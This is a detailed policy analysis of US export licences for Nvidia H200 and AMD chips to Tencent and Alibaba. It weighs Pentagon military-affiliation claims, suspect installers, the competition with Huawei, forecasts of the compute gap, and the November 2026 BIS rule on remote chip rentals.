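Tencent had been on the Pentagon's list for 11 months when Trump announced the H200 policy, counting from 7 January 2025. The Pentagon's June 2026 notice gives that date for the previous list, which added Tencent, and IEU Monitoring (2025) gives the same date for the original notice. Crowell & Moring give 2 January, probably because the Pentagon settled the list several days before publishing it. HeadTopics gives 30 June 2025, probably through confusion with the ban on Pentagon contracts, which began on 30 June 2026.

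Alibaba appeared on a version of the list on 13 February 2026, but the Pentagon withdrew that version minutes later without explanation, according to Hindustan Times' *Alibaba sues the US, seeking removal from Pentagon’s blacklist*. Press reports date the listing that stood to either 8 June or 10 June. Both dates are correct, because the Federal Register put the notice on public display on 8 June and printed it on 10 June. The licensing records end four weeks before 8 June.

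Alibaba was therefore not on the list when it got its licence. But officials almost certainly knew the Pentagon's view. Alibaba was approved for exactly 75,000 chips, a cap that officials were still discussing in March, so BIS probably granted the licence after the February posting. The Defense Department, which takes part in licence reviews, had very probably tried to list the company shortly before the approval.

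### The evidence against Alibaba

The most serious allegation comes from a White House memo dated 1 November 2025 that the Financial Times obtained. According to the memo, Alibaba provides technical support for Chinese military "operations" against American targets and gives the Chinese authorities and the PLA customer data, including internet addresses and payment records (TRT World, *Alibaba rejects report it aided Chinese military in targeting the US*).

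The memo draws on declassified intelligence but does not identify the targets, according to the Financial Times report, republished in Greek by Euro2day as *Η Alibaba σε ρόλο κατασκόπου υπέρ του κινεζικού στρατού*. The newspaper could not verify the claims, which Alibaba called "completely false" and blamed on "a rogue voice" trying to undermine Trump's trade deal with China. Outsiders can't judge who is right without the underlying intelligence. But the memo came from the White House five weeks before the President opened the H200 trade, so if officials believed it, Alibaba was an odd choice of approved buyer.

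The Pentagon's evidence in court is much milder. It consists mostly of news reports and other public documents, according to Global Voices. The evidence closest to the armed forces concerns Qianxun, a joint venture between Alibaba and Norinco, a state-owned military company. Qianxun uses China's Beidou satellites to provide precise positioning for cars, drones and phones. Alibaba gave up its 50% share in 2018, though its executives allegedly still control a large stake.

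Much of the rest concerns Alibaba's relations with the Chinese state. Alibaba built data centres with the state-owned operator China Mobile, sells software that filters out content banned in China, and has a representative on an AI standards committee under the industry ministry. State-backed investors also have influence over the boards of some of its subsidiaries through "golden shares". These ties are decent evidence that Alibaba works closely with the government, but they do little to show that it works for the army. Tencent is on the same standards committee, yet the Pentagon does not cite the ministry in Tencent's entry.

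Alibaba sued in June. It says it has an independent board and no military licence, and that every company operating in China, including American ones, has to comply with the ministry's rules. Alibaba argues in its petition that "a regulator is not an affiliate" (quoted in Associated Press, *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department*, 2026). This is a strong reply to the ministry argument, but it doesn't address the Norinco venture. Alibaba also complains that it sent the Pentagon detailed evidence over several months and never received an answer.

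Two other companies, the phone maker Xiaomi and the chip-equipment maker AMEC, got off the Pentagon's list after suing. A judge ruled against the drone maker DJI in a similar case in 2025, but DJI made some progress in an appeals court in August 2026.

On 26 October Alibaba won a preliminary injunction that bars the government from denying Pentagon contracts to companies for sharing lobbyists with Alibaba. Alibaba had cut ties with dozens of lobbyists after it was listed. Fakti's *Alibaba wins legal battle against Pentagon* (2026) calls the injunction a major victory, but Alibaba stays on the list, according to Reuters' *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist*. The judge wanted to examine the Pentagon's evidence before ruling on the listing itself.

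Alibaba also faces a lawsuit in which an investor accused it in August of misleading shareholders about whether the US government considered it a military company, according to Perera (2026), in *Alibaba Investor Says E-Com Giant Hid China Military, AI Risks*.

### Alibaba and Zhejiang Lab

The New York Times published more specific evidence in the week of the House disclosure. *How Nvidia chips came within reach of Chinese military despite restrictions*, by Mozur and Satariano, describes Zhejiang Lab, an AI laboratory that Alibaba co-founded in 2017. Some of its researchers study radio bursts from distant galaxies, while others work with the Chinese military. A job posting described work on combining AI with hacking. One researcher wrote a paper with air force academy scientists on simulating how to destroy or drive off a foreign aircraft carrier group.

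The lab's director, Wang Jian, was Alibaba's chief technology officer and created its cloud business. In 2025 he became an adviser to the PLA's National University of Defense Technology. The United States had restricted trade with the university in 2015 over supercomputers that it believed were using American chips to simulate nuclear explosions.

Alibaba also won contracts from Zhejiang Computility, a state-owned company, for three stages of a computing centre that provincial officials describe as built by the lab. Zhejiang Computility sells computing power to the lab and advertises access to export-controlled Nvidia chips.

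Mozur and Satariano could not establish whether Nvidia chips that Alibaba used through Megaspeed ever served the lab. Their findings don't concern the licensed H200s, none of which is known to have reached Alibaba. But they show a short route by which computing power could pass from Alibaba to military researchers, and a reviewer deciding on 75,000 more chips should have wanted to know about it. BIS could not have read the article in the spring, but it could have read many of its sources, which included academic journals, procurement documents and patent filings.

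An Alibaba spokeswoman called any suggestion that the company serves the military "groundless" and said its cloud contracts prohibit military use. Such a clause allows Alibaba to cut off a customer that violates it, but doesn't show how often Alibaba checks how customers use its cloud.

### The evidence against Tencent

There is much less public evidence about Tencent, even though it was listed first. The Pentagon has not publicly explained the "indirect" affiliation with the PLA. Tencent's shares fell 7.2% in a day when the listing was published in January 2025. Yicai Global's *CATL, Tencent, Other Firms Deny Alleged Military Ties* reports that the company called the listing "clearly a mistake" and said it was neither a military company nor a military supplier. Tencent promised to clear up the matter with the US authorities and had not gone to court by October 2026.

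In November 2026 Reuters reported that companies linked to Alice Huang, the former Megaspeed executive, had listed AI servers at a Shanghai data centre as security for financing. An arm of AVIC, China's state aerospace and defence group, financed 128 of the servers. In 2020 Tencent had agreed with the local district government to jointly develop an AI computing centre, and a company filing from that year identified the data centre's developer as Tencent's partner on the project.

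Tencent says it never developed, owned or operated the site and that others used its name without permission. The 2020 filing makes that denial hard to accept in full. Still, the records are weak evidence of a military tie. They show only that a defence group paid for equipment in a building associated with Tencent, not that Tencent bought, rented or ran the servers, or that the servers contained banned chips.

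### Who was going to install the chips?

Nvidia and AMD themselves rated the risk of diversion "low" in every application, and BIS was supposed to check their assessment.

The proposed installers are one reason for doubt. An installer sets up the servers in the buyer's data centre, so it handles the chips before the buyer can use them. Many of Nvidia's applications named Maginfra, Beijing New Matrix or Aivres Systems as possible installers, according to Dhar. New York Times reporters visited the Chinese offices of Maginfra and New Matrix and found them empty. Nobody at those addresses had heard of either company, and there was little about them online. RedState also names Shanghai Jiatang and ZTE Kangxun as installers listed in the applications. ZTE Kangxun is apparently part of the telecoms group ZTE.

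| Possible installer | What the New York Times reported |
|---|---|
| Maginfra | Empty office; shares staff and patents with Inspur, a Chinese server maker under US trade restrictions |
| Beijing New Matrix | Empty office; two owners linked to a company that Commerce put under restrictions in 2024 |
| Aivres Systems | Tied to Inspur; exported billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to Megaspeed |
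| Shanghai Jiatang | Linked to Datang Telecom, a state-owned supplier to the PLA |

In May 2025, BIS told exporters to watch for empty offices, customers with almost no online presence and large orders from new buyers. Nvidia had this guidance for months before applying for licences. An empty office doesn't prove smuggling, because a company may register one address and work at another. The newspaper published its findings about the firms in September and October 2026, too late for the spring reviews, but Nvidia and BIS could have checked the office addresses themselves.

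Some accounts describe these companies as buyers, including the Tom's Hardware headline *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips*. Dhar describes both sales to the three firms and their role as installers. Brian Mast, the committee's chairman, called Maginfra and New Matrix "fake companies" but discussed Commerce's approval of them only as a hypothetical. The companies may have been both buyers and installers, but there is better evidence that they were possible installers.

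No published account shows whether the applications for Tencent or Alibaba named any of these firms. Dhar says "many" of Nvidia's requests did, and RedState lists the installers without matching them to buyers. The requests that named these firms could plausibly include one for Tencent or Alibaba, but that is a guess. The reports cover only Nvidia's applications, so they are not evidence against AMD's sale to Tencent.

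Alibaba had dealings with Megaspeed, which bought from Aivres. Megaspeed's records include $3.6 billion in deposits from an Alibaba unit and an $804 million order for Nvidia's newer GB300 systems from a supplier linked to Inspur, according to *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its ‘policy is to comply’* (Stanciuc, 2026). Those dealings concerned computing power outside China and are not covered by the H200 licences, but they would still have been a good reason to look closely at who would handle Alibaba's chips.

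### The dispute over the review

Nvidia's spokesman, John Rizzo, said all the company's shipments were legal and had government authorisation. He also pointed to the licences' strict conditions and limited volumes. AMD said it complied with US law and had rigorous procedures for doing so. The Commerce Department replied that several agencies had deliberated over the decisions.

Even if all of this is true, it doesn't explain why applications that named Maginfra and New Matrix carried a "low" risk rating, or what BIS did to check that rating. Commerce's answer also leaves open whether the Defense Department supported the sale to Tencent, which is on the department's own list. If it did, it may have judged that limits on the use of the chips were enough protection. The critics have a much stronger case if the department objected and was overruled.

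Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who worked on technology at the National Security Council, is the bluntest of those critics. He said the approvals raised doubts about whether Commerce had conducted "any serious national security review", according to Korea JoongAng Daily. The installers give him good grounds for doubt. Tencent's listing is a weaker argument, because it did not forbid the sale and the Pentagon gave no details that BIS could have weighed in public. His criticism applies only to the decision to approve the licences. The records show no shipments by 11 May, so they are not evidence that a careless review had put chips in military hands.

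## Was it wise to allow the sales?

On the evidence up to December 2026, critics of the sales had the better argument, though far fewer chips reached China than they expected. The policy mainly aimed to take business from Huawei, but Huawei already sells about as many AI chips as it can make, so an H200 sold to Tencent mostly adds to China's computing power.

### The case for selling

Jensen Huang defended the sales before House committees on 1 December 2026. He argued that the United States benefits most when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology, because the US government can then influence who gets the most advanced chips. In his view, restricting American suppliers gives Huawei a protected home market to grow in. He compared the danger with 5G mobile networks, where he thinks the United States gave up its leadership to China. Huang also accepted that national security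 should rule out some sales and that Americans should get the best chips first, according to CBS News' *Read Jensen Huang's opening statement from his closed-door congressional hearing*.

David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser when Trump announced the policy, wanted to sell China older chips to weaken Huawei. Bloomberg Law's *Trump AI Czar David Sacks Defends Reversal of China Chip Curbs* (2025) reported that he had made the same argument for the H20 in July 2025, saying that the United States was not selling its "latest and greatest" chips. Officials noted that the H200 was 18 months behind Nvidia's newest chips and believed that Huawei's 384-chip system already offered comparable power, according to Transport Topics' *China Turns Away Nvidia H200 Despite US Export Approval*, a reprinted Bloomberg story.

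Supporters of the sales also point to software. Nvidia's chips work directly with the tools that most AI developers use, such as PyTorch, while Huawei's software is built around its own tool, MindSpore. *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, argues that switching is slow and costly, so developers who have moved to Huawei may not want to return to Nvidia. Supporters add that Chinese revenue helps pay for American research. Huang put China's data-centre market at $50 billion for 2025.

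Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, offered a more modest defence in July, when he told Congress that "very few" H200s had gone to China, according to AsiaOne. That may reassure critics, but it conflicts with Sacks's aim, which required Chinese companies to buy many of the chips.

### The case against

*China's AI Chip Deficit*, Chris McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that China's main shortage is computing power. According to McGuire, China equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity generation, but not in AI hardware. DeepSeek has repeatedly named computing power as its biggest constraint. On this view, the H200 gives China the one important thing it can't yet make in quantity.

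Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in January that the sales would "supercharge" Beijing's military modernisation (The Star, *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China*, 2026). Brian Mast, the committee's chairman, argued that AI helps to improve other AI, so a lead compounds (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast Delivers Opening Remarks at Hearing*, 2026). If he is right, extra chips do more harm early in the race than later.

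The leading Democrats also criticise the motives behind the policy. Gregory Meeks said in July that Trump had turned export controls into a bargaining chip in talks with China. On 3 December, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of raising Nvidia's profits by putting national security at risk (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). Dario Amodei, head of the AI developer Anthropic, opposes selling China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Like Huang, he has a commercial interest in the outcome, since Anthropic competes with Chinese developers.

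### Does an H200 replace a Huawei chip?

Sacks's plan works only if a company that buys H200s then buys fewer Huawei chips. In *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?*, a study for the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, Khan, Burga and colleagues (2025) argue that this is unlikely. Export controls on chipmaking equipment and a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, keep Huawei's output well below Chinese demand. American sales would reduce Huawei's share of the market, but Huawei could still sell every chip it made.

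Huawei's output has grown since then. McGuire assumed that it would make one million AI chips in 2026, or two million in his "aggressive" scenario, split evenly between the Ascend 910C and the 950. By TPP, those totals equal about 650,000 and 1.3 million H200s. Epoch AI estimates the equivalent of 880,000 H200s for the year. Khan and colleagues forecast that China would make 1–2% as much AI computing power as the United States in 2026. If Nvidia accounts for 63% of American production, as they assume, Huawei alone would make about 2.4% of the American total. China seems to have done somewhat better than its American critics expected, but Huawei still admits that it cannot supply its home market.

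Huawei's chips also perform worse in practice than their specifications suggest. McGuire reports that DeepSeek's researchers found the 910C performed 60% as well as Nvidia's H100, although it has about 80% of the H100's TPP. Huawei's first planned chip to beat the H200 on both speed and memory bandwidth is the Ascend 960, due at the end of 2027.

Huang has described the gap as much smaller. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Blablová and Rahman (2025) quote him saying that China is "right behind us". They agree that Chinese hardware has been catching up on several measures, but expect production bottlenecks to keep China behind. Asking prices for H200 servers on the mainland tripled in the year to October 2026, which also suggests that Chinese buyers don't treat Huawei's chips as a close substitute.

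Some of Huawei's earlier progress may also have depended on foreign factories. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House panel on China, wrote that its gains came from a chip it had obtained illegally through shell companies, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump's decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*. McGuire says the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made nearly three million pieces of silicon for Huawei's AI chips in 2023 and 2024. If Huawei was still using that stock in 2025, Chinese factories could produce less than its sales that year suggested.

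This weakens Huang's comparison with 5G. Huawei was able to build enough 5G equipment to sell around the world, but a protected home market for AI chips mostly gives it orders it can't fill. But guaranteed demand encourages investment in new factories, so the comparison could fit better if China gets around the controls on chipmaking equipment.

### Would Chinese developers stay dependent?

Chinese developers depended on American chips in 2025 and 2026. Khan and colleagues say that these developers train their models overwhelmingly on American chips. Tom's Hardware noted that Tencent reportedly trained Hunyuan-Large on H20s. The evidence for Alibaba is less direct, because it may have used the computing power it rented in South-East Asia only to run models.

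H200 sales were not needed to maintain this dependence. Chinese companies could rent American chips abroad until November 2026 and order Nvidia's weaker graphics cards, which use the same software. Dependence also gives Washington influence only if Washington might cut off the supply, and fear of another cut-off is one likely reason Beijing held back.

Restricting access probably sped up the move to Chinese chips at first, because each ban forced companies that had preferred Nvidia to look for alternatives.

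Restoring access to US chips did little to reverse China's move to domestic ones. Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20 even after Washington allowed them again. In the week Trump announced the H200 policy, Bloomberg reported that China was considering incentives worth up to $70 billion for its chipmakers. Khan and colleagues had predicted that Beijing would support demand for Chinese chips whatever the United States did, and its later behaviour supports that prediction. So few H200s arrived that the effect of a plentiful supply remains untested.

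### How each side reads Beijing's refusal

Sacks concluded within days of Trump's announcement that China had worked out the plan's purpose. He told Bloomberg that Beijing was refusing the chips "because they want to prop up and subsidize Huawei". This supports his view that H200s would have hurt Huawei, but it also shows that the policy was flawed, because Beijing could stop it by refusing imports. Huang had admitted before the announcement that he had no idea whether China would accept the H200.

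McGuire thought Beijing's refusal of the H20 was "almost certainly" a negotiating tactic to get better chips. Washington then offered a better chip, the H200, as this theory would predict. But Beijing kept restricting imports, which is hard to explain as bargaining alone unless it was holding out for Blackwell.

*Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), by Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, gives a more convincing explanation. They argue that ambiguity helps Beijing by preserving its leverage in talks with Washington, keeping buyers interested in Huawei, and letting officials cut off imports once Chinese chips are good enough.

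Beijing's limited permissions of July 2026, for training only, fit this account well. They let China fill a gap with American chips while protecting the part of the market where Huawei competes best. This was a poor result for Sacks's policy, although the numbers were small enough to limit the harm critics feared.

### Are the chips too old to matter?

The H200, a Hopper chip, was not obsolete when Trump approved its sale. Khan and colleagues report that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented AI clusters ran mainly on Hopper chips in December 2025. They found that developers had trained leading models on each recent generation of chips for about four years, and they expected Hoppers to remain useful for this throughout 2026.

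They also estimate that a Chinese developer could match an American Blackwell cluster for training by buying more H200s, at about 50% extra cost. Nvidia advertises Blackwell as 30 times better than the H200 at running models, but Khan and colleagues think most of that advantage comes from the choice of comparison:

- Nvidia ran Blackwell at 4 bits and the H200 at 8 bits, which accounts for a factor of 2.
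- The test needed fast links among more than eight chips, which accounts for a factor of 3.5.
- A Blackwell chip costs more, which accounts for a factor of 2.5.

Dividing 30 by all three adjustments leaves Blackwell with an advantage of about 1.7 times for the same money. The second adjustment is the most doubtful. It assumes either that the job doesn't need such large networks or that a Chinese buyer can build them from H200s, although Nvidia no longer seems to sell Hopper systems of that kind. Without that adjustment, Blackwell's advantage is 6 times.

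The argument that the chips are old is stronger now that Nvidia has the much more efficient Rubin. With each month that Beijing delayed an order, the H200s in it became less useful for competing with American developers.

Moolenaar argues that Nvidia's newest chip, Rubin, is the wrong comparison. He wants export limits to stay just ahead of what China can make at scale. The H200 has twice the TPP of Huawei's newest chip, so it would probably exceed his limit until at least the end of 2027. His standard is the better guide to how much a chip would help China, but the comparison with Rubin is more useful for judging whether China could catch up.

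### What was the revenue worth?

Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales to China in the quarter to October 2026 were equivalent to $9.6 billion a year, close to the $10 billion Bloomberg's analysts had predicted for the H200. But sales had been much lower the quarter before, and Nvidia then stopped shipping. It also recorded a $0.4 billion charge on H200s in the first half of its financial year and said Chinese restrictions had kept it from selling everything it had licences for, EconoTimes reports.

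Even the better quarter's sales were only about 2% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, so they are unlikely to have changed how much research it could afford. The net gain was probably smaller, because newly made H200s use scarce factory capacity and memory that could be used for better chips. TSMC's chief executive said its advanced capacity was "about three times short" of demand, and the largest maker of high-bandwidth memory had sold its entire output for 2026, according to CNAS. This trade-off doesn't apply to H200s that Nvidia already had in stock.

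### Forecasts of the gap in computing power

Several studies estimated how H200 exports would affect the American lead. All come from critics of the sales, so their assumptions deserve attention.

Khan and colleagues compared the AI computing power that the United States and China would each gain from chips made in 2026. With no exports and no smuggling, the United States would gain 21 times as much as China if American developers calculated at 8 bits, or 49 times as much if they made full use of Blackwell's 4-bit arithmetic. Khan and colleagues also modelled nine export scenarios. They assumed that Chinese buyers would spend as much on H200s as they would have spent on Blackwell chips, with up to $15 billion in subsidies, and would also smuggle in some Blackwells. With unlimited H200 sales, the United States would gain 1.3 to 4.0 times as much as China at 8 bits, and 2.1 to 6.7 times as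 much at 4 bits.

Egan and Sanders instead estimated how many chips the January rule would allow. They took Epoch AI's sales data, assumed that about 85% of the chips had gone to American users, and halved the result to reflect the 50% cap. By this estimate, China could buy the equivalent of 890,000 H200s. They averaged two outside forecasts to estimate that China would produce the equivalent of 390,000 in 2026. The permitted exports would therefore have more than tripled China's new supply.

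Two other estimates are similar. McGuire's *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China* calculated that one million H200s would raise the computing power China installed in 2026 by 250%. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* found an increase of more than 250% at the export cap. These percentages imply Chinese production of about 350,000 to 400,000 H200-equivalents. Based on Epoch AI's later figure of 880,000 for Huawei alone, exports at the cap would have roughly doubled the supply.

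The sales data behind the CNAS estimate also suggest that AMD can't use most of its licences. Egan and Sanders put AMD's total MI325X sales at the equivalent of 97,000 H200s, or about 73,000 chips. If 85% went to American customers, the 50% cap would let AMD send about 31,000 chips to China. BIS approved 300,000, including 75,000 for Tencent. Unless AMD sold many more chips in the United States before it applied, the cap would not allow it to fill even Tencent's share.

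Known deliveries are far below the largest forecasts. McGuire's December scenario had three million H200s going to China in 2026, with 750,000 each for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance. Tencent is known to have received about 10,000. The table below compares Nvidia's expected 2026 output with Huawei's output plus imported H200s, using Epoch AI's estimates of 23 million H100-equivalents for Nvidia and 880,000 for Huawei.

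| H200s reaching mainland China | Nvidia's output as a multiple of China's supply |
|---|---|
| None | 26 |
| 20,000: reported deliveries to Tencent and ByteDance by August | 26 |
| 122,000: the most that Nvidia's Hopper revenue would cover at $27,000 a chip | 23 |
| 580,000: all the Nvidia chips approved by 11 May | 16 |
| 3 million: McGuire's scenario | 6 |

This is only a rough measure of the national gap, because Nvidia also sells to other countries and the table leaves out other chipmakers, smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Still, it shows how much the outcome depended on volume. Carnegie Endowment (2025) had also argued in December that the main question was whether the United States sold a few hundred thousand such chips or several million.

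Most of the forecasts described what would happen if China took the chips, so the actual deliveries don't show that the forecasters' reasoning was bad. But the critics did underestimate Beijing's willingness to go without. It is fairer to judge the decision by the 580,000 chips approved than by the number delivered, since American officials could not count on China to refuse the chips.

### Is a cloud company a riskier buyer than a carmaker?

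A cloud company is a riskier buyer in one important way, because outsiders routinely use its chips. BIS approved 4,000 Nvidia chips for the carmaker BYD. If BYD said it would use them to develop its own cars and then rented them to outsiders, the rental itself would be a warning sign. Renting out chips is ordinary business for Alibaba, and a forbidden customer may look much like a permitted one.

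Egan and Sanders favour technology that verifies a chip's location, but this would not stop a remote user from running programs on a chip that never leaves the approved building. They also doubt that Alibaba would report a customer against the wishes of the Chinese authorities, since Chinese law requires companies to assist the military and security services.

China's military could benefit without using the chips itself. IAPS says scholars have documented dozens of its tenders for tools built on DeepSeek's models. A cloud company that trains general-purpose models can indirectly improve such tools, whereas a carmaker's driving software has fewer uses. Huang said for years that he was certain China was not using American chips to train weapons, but he gave no such assurance when questioned in December, according to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously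 said about China* (2026).

However, China's armed forces could give their own projects priority for Chinese chips. An extra H200 might then mainly help a commercial user with lower priority. Critics of the sales therefore have a stronger argument when they warn that the sales will improve Chinese models than when they suggest that the armed forces would otherwise have no computing power.

Sales to carmakers carry risks too. Under the earlier assumptions, BYD's 4,000 chips could train two or three models the size of Qwen3-235B in 90 days. A company outside the AI business may also be more tempted to pass chips it doesn't need to others. The ride-hailing company DiDi had a larger allotment than Alibaba. Its plans deserved at least as much scrutiny as Alibaba's, because a cloud company's need for chips is easy to understand.

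### Does a cap of 75,000 answer the worry?

The cap of 75,000 chips per buyer addresses the fear of one enormous Chinese training cluster. IAPS calculates that DeepSeek would need 280,000 H200s to match Colossus 2, a data centre of Elon Musk's company xAI, as it stood in March 2026. One buyer's allowance would be just over a quarter of that. Four buyers together could exceed that number, but they would have to put their chips in one place or train across distant sites, where slow connections would waste much of the chips' speed.

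Splitting the chips among buyers matters much less for running models, because each user's question can go to a different site. IAPS estimates that 100,000 H200s could in theory serve more than 800 million people a month with DeepSeek's models. At that rate, 75,000 could serve about 600 million. Research also divides easily into separate experiments, and Carnegie notes that OpenAI used most of its computing power for research in 2024. For both purposes, China's total matters more than any one company's share, and a limit per buyer controls the total only if officials also limit the number of buyers. The overall ceiling of about one million chips was therefore the more important restriction.

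Neither limit does much to prevent military access, since a military laboratory could do useful work with a small fraction of 75,000 chips. Only screening customers could prevent that, and the screening depends largely on the cloud companies.

The cap also weakens the argument for selling. Sacks wanted Chinese companies to buy American chips instead of Huawei's, and Huang wants them to keep building on American technology. Alibaba could buy only 8% of the chips it sought, so it still had to look to Huawei and other suppliers for much of the rest.

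## What are the licences worth now?

Tencent's and Alibaba's licences were apparently still valid on 5 December 2026, but the companies were getting few chips under them because Nvidia had stopped shipping and Beijing was still blocking most imports. The licences' main value is that sales can restart without a new application to Washington if Nvidia and Beijing both change their minds.

### Have the licences lapsed?

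Neither the government nor the sellers have announced that BIS revoked or suspended the licences. When Nvidia told investors on 17 November that it had stopped shipping, it still called the products "licensed" and didn't mention any change in its permission. The rule BIS released the day before left the H200 policy in place. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), direct sales to China still face a presumption of denial, apart from a limited case-by-case route for lower-performance chips. BIS opened that route in January.

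BIS's *News and Updates* (2026) lists nothing after 16 November. This is weak evidence that the licences still stand, because BIS can revoke a licence without notice and individual decisions are normally confidential. The page also omits the restrictions that BIS placed on Megaspeed in late November, so it isn't a complete record even of public actions.

The licences have probably not expired. Under federal regulations, export licences normally last four years, so those granted by May 2026 would run until about 2030 unless BIS set a shorter term.

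A bigger legal risk is a false statement in an application, which would void the licence. Critics dispute the sellers' ratings of diversion risk as "low", but these judgements are harder to prove false than statements of fact.

Nvidia's halt does not affect AMD's separate licence to supply Tencent's subsidiary. AMD has not announced a halt of its own, so it can apparently still ship, although the 50% cap may stop it from filling the whole order.

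### Will Nvidia start selling again?

Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* reported that Nvidia had no current plans for further shipments. Nvidia's position could change quickly. On 17 November its chairman, Harvey Jones, said the board did not intend to reinstate Jensen Huang as chief executive (The Vanguard USA, 2026), but the board unanimously reinstated him six days later.

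Huang's return puts the leading advocate of selling to China back in charge. Nvidia also has a financial reason to resume those sales, because most of its stockpile in Hong Kong is probably unsold. But it doesn't need Chinese sales to keep growing. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year. Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, replied that the backlog of orders for newer chips such as Rubin was large enough to prevent any effect on total revenue.

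Huang's testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December made it harder to defend new sales. He said he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia chief acknowledges chip smuggling to China*. He blamed supply chains that extend beyond Nvidia's direct customers. This weakens the "low" risk ratings because it means Nvidia can lose track of its chips after the first sale, though it doesn't show that anyone diverted a licensed H200.

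Huang also needs political support to revive the trade, and it comes mainly from President Trump. Trump told the New York Times on 3 December that he might reconsider his backing after reviewing the full hearing, then reaffirmed it the next day. Senators of both parties were hostile. Pete Ricketts, a Republican, told Huang he didn't believe a word of his testimony.

### The November rule on renting chips abroad

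On 16 November BIS released a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting large amounts of American computing power in other countries. Direct sales already needed licences, but Chinese companies could still rent chips remotely, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day the House committee published the licensing records.

A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to a company with Chinese headquarters or a Chinese parent. Headquarters in Hong Kong count as Chinese. Using the TPP figures given earlier, the threshold works out at about:

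- 758 H200s (12,000,000 ÷ 15,832)
- 222 of Nvidia's B300 Blackwell chips (12,000,000 ÷ 54,000)
- 86 Rubin chips (12,000,000 ÷ 140,000)

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at roughly 750 H100s or H200s. The 10,000 H200s that reached Tencent have about 13 times that much computing power.

The obligation continues after the chips arrive. If a data centre in Malaysia buys chips for local customers and later rents Alibaba more than the threshold amount, BIS treats the change as a new transfer that needs permission. Going through an intermediary doesn't avoid the rule, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A supplier must also collect evidence of how the data centre checks who owns its customers, and treat a refusal to provide it as a warning sign.

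Data centres that already rent this much computing power to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. BIS will consider applications case by case, so some rentals may continue. Alibaba faces another problem because one of its suppliers in South-East Asia was Megaspeed. BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List from 23 November as part of an action against seven entities in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, according to IBTimes UK's *'Not to Stab Each Other': Senator Wants Howard Lutnick and Scott Bessent* (2026).

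The threshold applies to a single data centre or a group of linked ones, so a Chinese company might be able to rent just under the limit at many separate sites. Sites count as linked if they share computing resources, balance their workloads or copy data between them to work as one system. The company could run unrelated jobs at each site, but combining the sites to train one large model would bring them under the rule.

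There is also an exception for systems that only recommend products or content, which could help an online retailer such as Alibaba. It doesn't cover systems that generate text, images or software. Katten warn that the rule's introduction seems to contradict the exception, because it lists operators of recommendation systems among those who need a licence after 90 days.

Besides the limit on rentals, the rule requires licences for advanced AI chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is American. Alibaba and ByteDance had wanted chips for data centres in three of those countries.

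### Chips that foreign factories make for Chinese designers

The rule also restricts AI chips that Chinese companies design and pay foreign factories, such as TSMC or South Korea's Samsung, to make. The United States can regulate these chips because the factories use American technology.

BIS presumes that a logic chip made with the most advanced processes is a data-centre AI chip, which needs a licence. Factories and packaging companies previously had several ways to overcome this presumption. BIS removed two of them and narrowed others for chips whose designer is headquartered in China or has a Chinese parent, so the designer now generally needs BIS's approval. Without that approval, the factory needs a licence wherever it sends the chips, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

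According to Korea JoongAng Daily, the Financial Times reported that Samsung and TSMC had halted some shipments to Chinese customers while they waited for licences. Huawei's Chinese-made chips don't depend on their factories. But if other Chinese chip designers lose access to TSMC and Samsung, they will have to compete with Huawei for the limited capacity of Chinese factories.

### Why direct purchases now matter more

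Renting had given Chinese companies access to better chips than the H200. The AI developer Moonshot had signed a $150 million contract to use B300s in Indonesia from 2027, but after the rule came out it cancelled the contract and suspended talks on other deals. Now that large rentals are restricted, the H200 and MI325X are the most powerful American chips that Tencent and Alibaba can legally obtain in large numbers without a further US licence. Alibaba would need to rent from about 100 unlinked foreign sites, each just below the threshold, to match the computing power of 75,000 H200s.

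Alibaba seems to have wanted most of its American chips for use overseas. Nvidia applied to sell it 610,000 chips and ByteDance 508,000, according to HeadTopics' *US Approves Nvidia and AMD GPU Sales to Chinese Military-Linked Entities*. The total, 1,118,000, closely matches the "more than 1.1 million" that BIS refused for South-East Asia. If these are the same applications, Alibaba wanted almost two-thirds of its 950,000 chips for that region. The other 340,000 or so would have been for mainland China, and BIS would have approved 22% of those.

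The licences could replace only part of the lost rentals. The H200s licensed for Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance would cost about $6 billion, while Jefferies' lowest estimate of Nvidia's lost revenue is $44 billion. The figures aren't directly comparable because the rule affects other customers too, but the difference is large. The companies' orders for Nvidia's weaker RTX Pro 5500 could make up some of it.

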